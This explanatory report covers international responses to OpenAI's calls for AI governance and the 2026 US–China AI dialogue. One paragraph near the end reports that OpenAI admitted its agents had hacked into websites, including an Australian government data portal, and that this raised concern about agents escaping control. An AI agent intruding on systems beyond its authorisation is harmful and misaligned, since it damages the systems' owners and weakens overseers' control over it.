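The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There is no public confirmation yet that it took place. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides use it to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

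### Other governments

The United Nations gave the IAEA idea its friendliest early response. Two days after Altman's Beijing address, Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

India was polite and noncommittal. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said in June 2023 that he had nothing against the "United Nations of AI" that Altman wanted, but that India had its own ideas and would go ahead with its own rules. There seems to be no record of an Indian government reply to Altman's 2026 speech in New Delhi or to OpenAI's talk of democratic AI.

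The United Arab Emirates responded by agreeing to a data centre project. Its leaders do not appear to have commented publicly on the democratic values OpenAI attached to the project. They had little reason to, since the deal gave them American chips without requiring any political change.

Russia has not publicly answered Altman either, although he quoted Putin in the op-ed. In November 2023, eight months before the op-ed, Putin called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous, but he was complaining about Western models in general. When Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, covered the new US–China dialogue, it reported Bessent's remarks and added no Russian view.

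At the 2026 Security Council meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the following year. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Both ministers' positions were closer to what Altman was asking for than the US government's was.

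### How much did OpenAI's words matter?

As far as the public evidence shows, Beijing and Washington responded very little to what OpenAI said. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons less than four months after Altman wrote that there was "no third option". In 2026 Trump and Xi set up their dialogue while OpenAI was still calling China a competitor in one text and asking for global standards in others. OpenAI's friendlier words in 2023 had not brought the governments together either. Washington tightened its chip controls four months after Altman addressed the Beijing conference by video link.

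Beijing kept talking to Washington about AI in November 2026 despite new American restrictions. Washington announced new curbs on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Xi needed Trump to stop further export controls. Since the restrictions themselves did not end the talks, a company's letter asking for restrictions was unlikely to do so.

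OpenAI's software has affected the agenda more visibly than its leaders' arguments have. The Straits Times noted that concern about AI agents escaping control grew after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, used those attacks to explain why a hotline would help. If an American company's agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

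Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that Trump's confidence in America's lead was another reason for the talks, because it gives him more freedom to approve them. That fits Lehane's remark in May 2026 that the United States could use its lead to build a governance body. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, and in Shenzhen Trump again rejected "globalist regulation".

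Company rhetoric can still affect Beijing through American policy. If Lehane persuades Washington to restrict something, China will respond to the restriction, whoever suggested it. But his influence on Washington is hard to trace, because the November curbs only partly match his requests. Chinese officials may also have discussed OpenAI's texts at length in private, and their internal assessments would be the best evidence of whether those texts affected their view of the United States.
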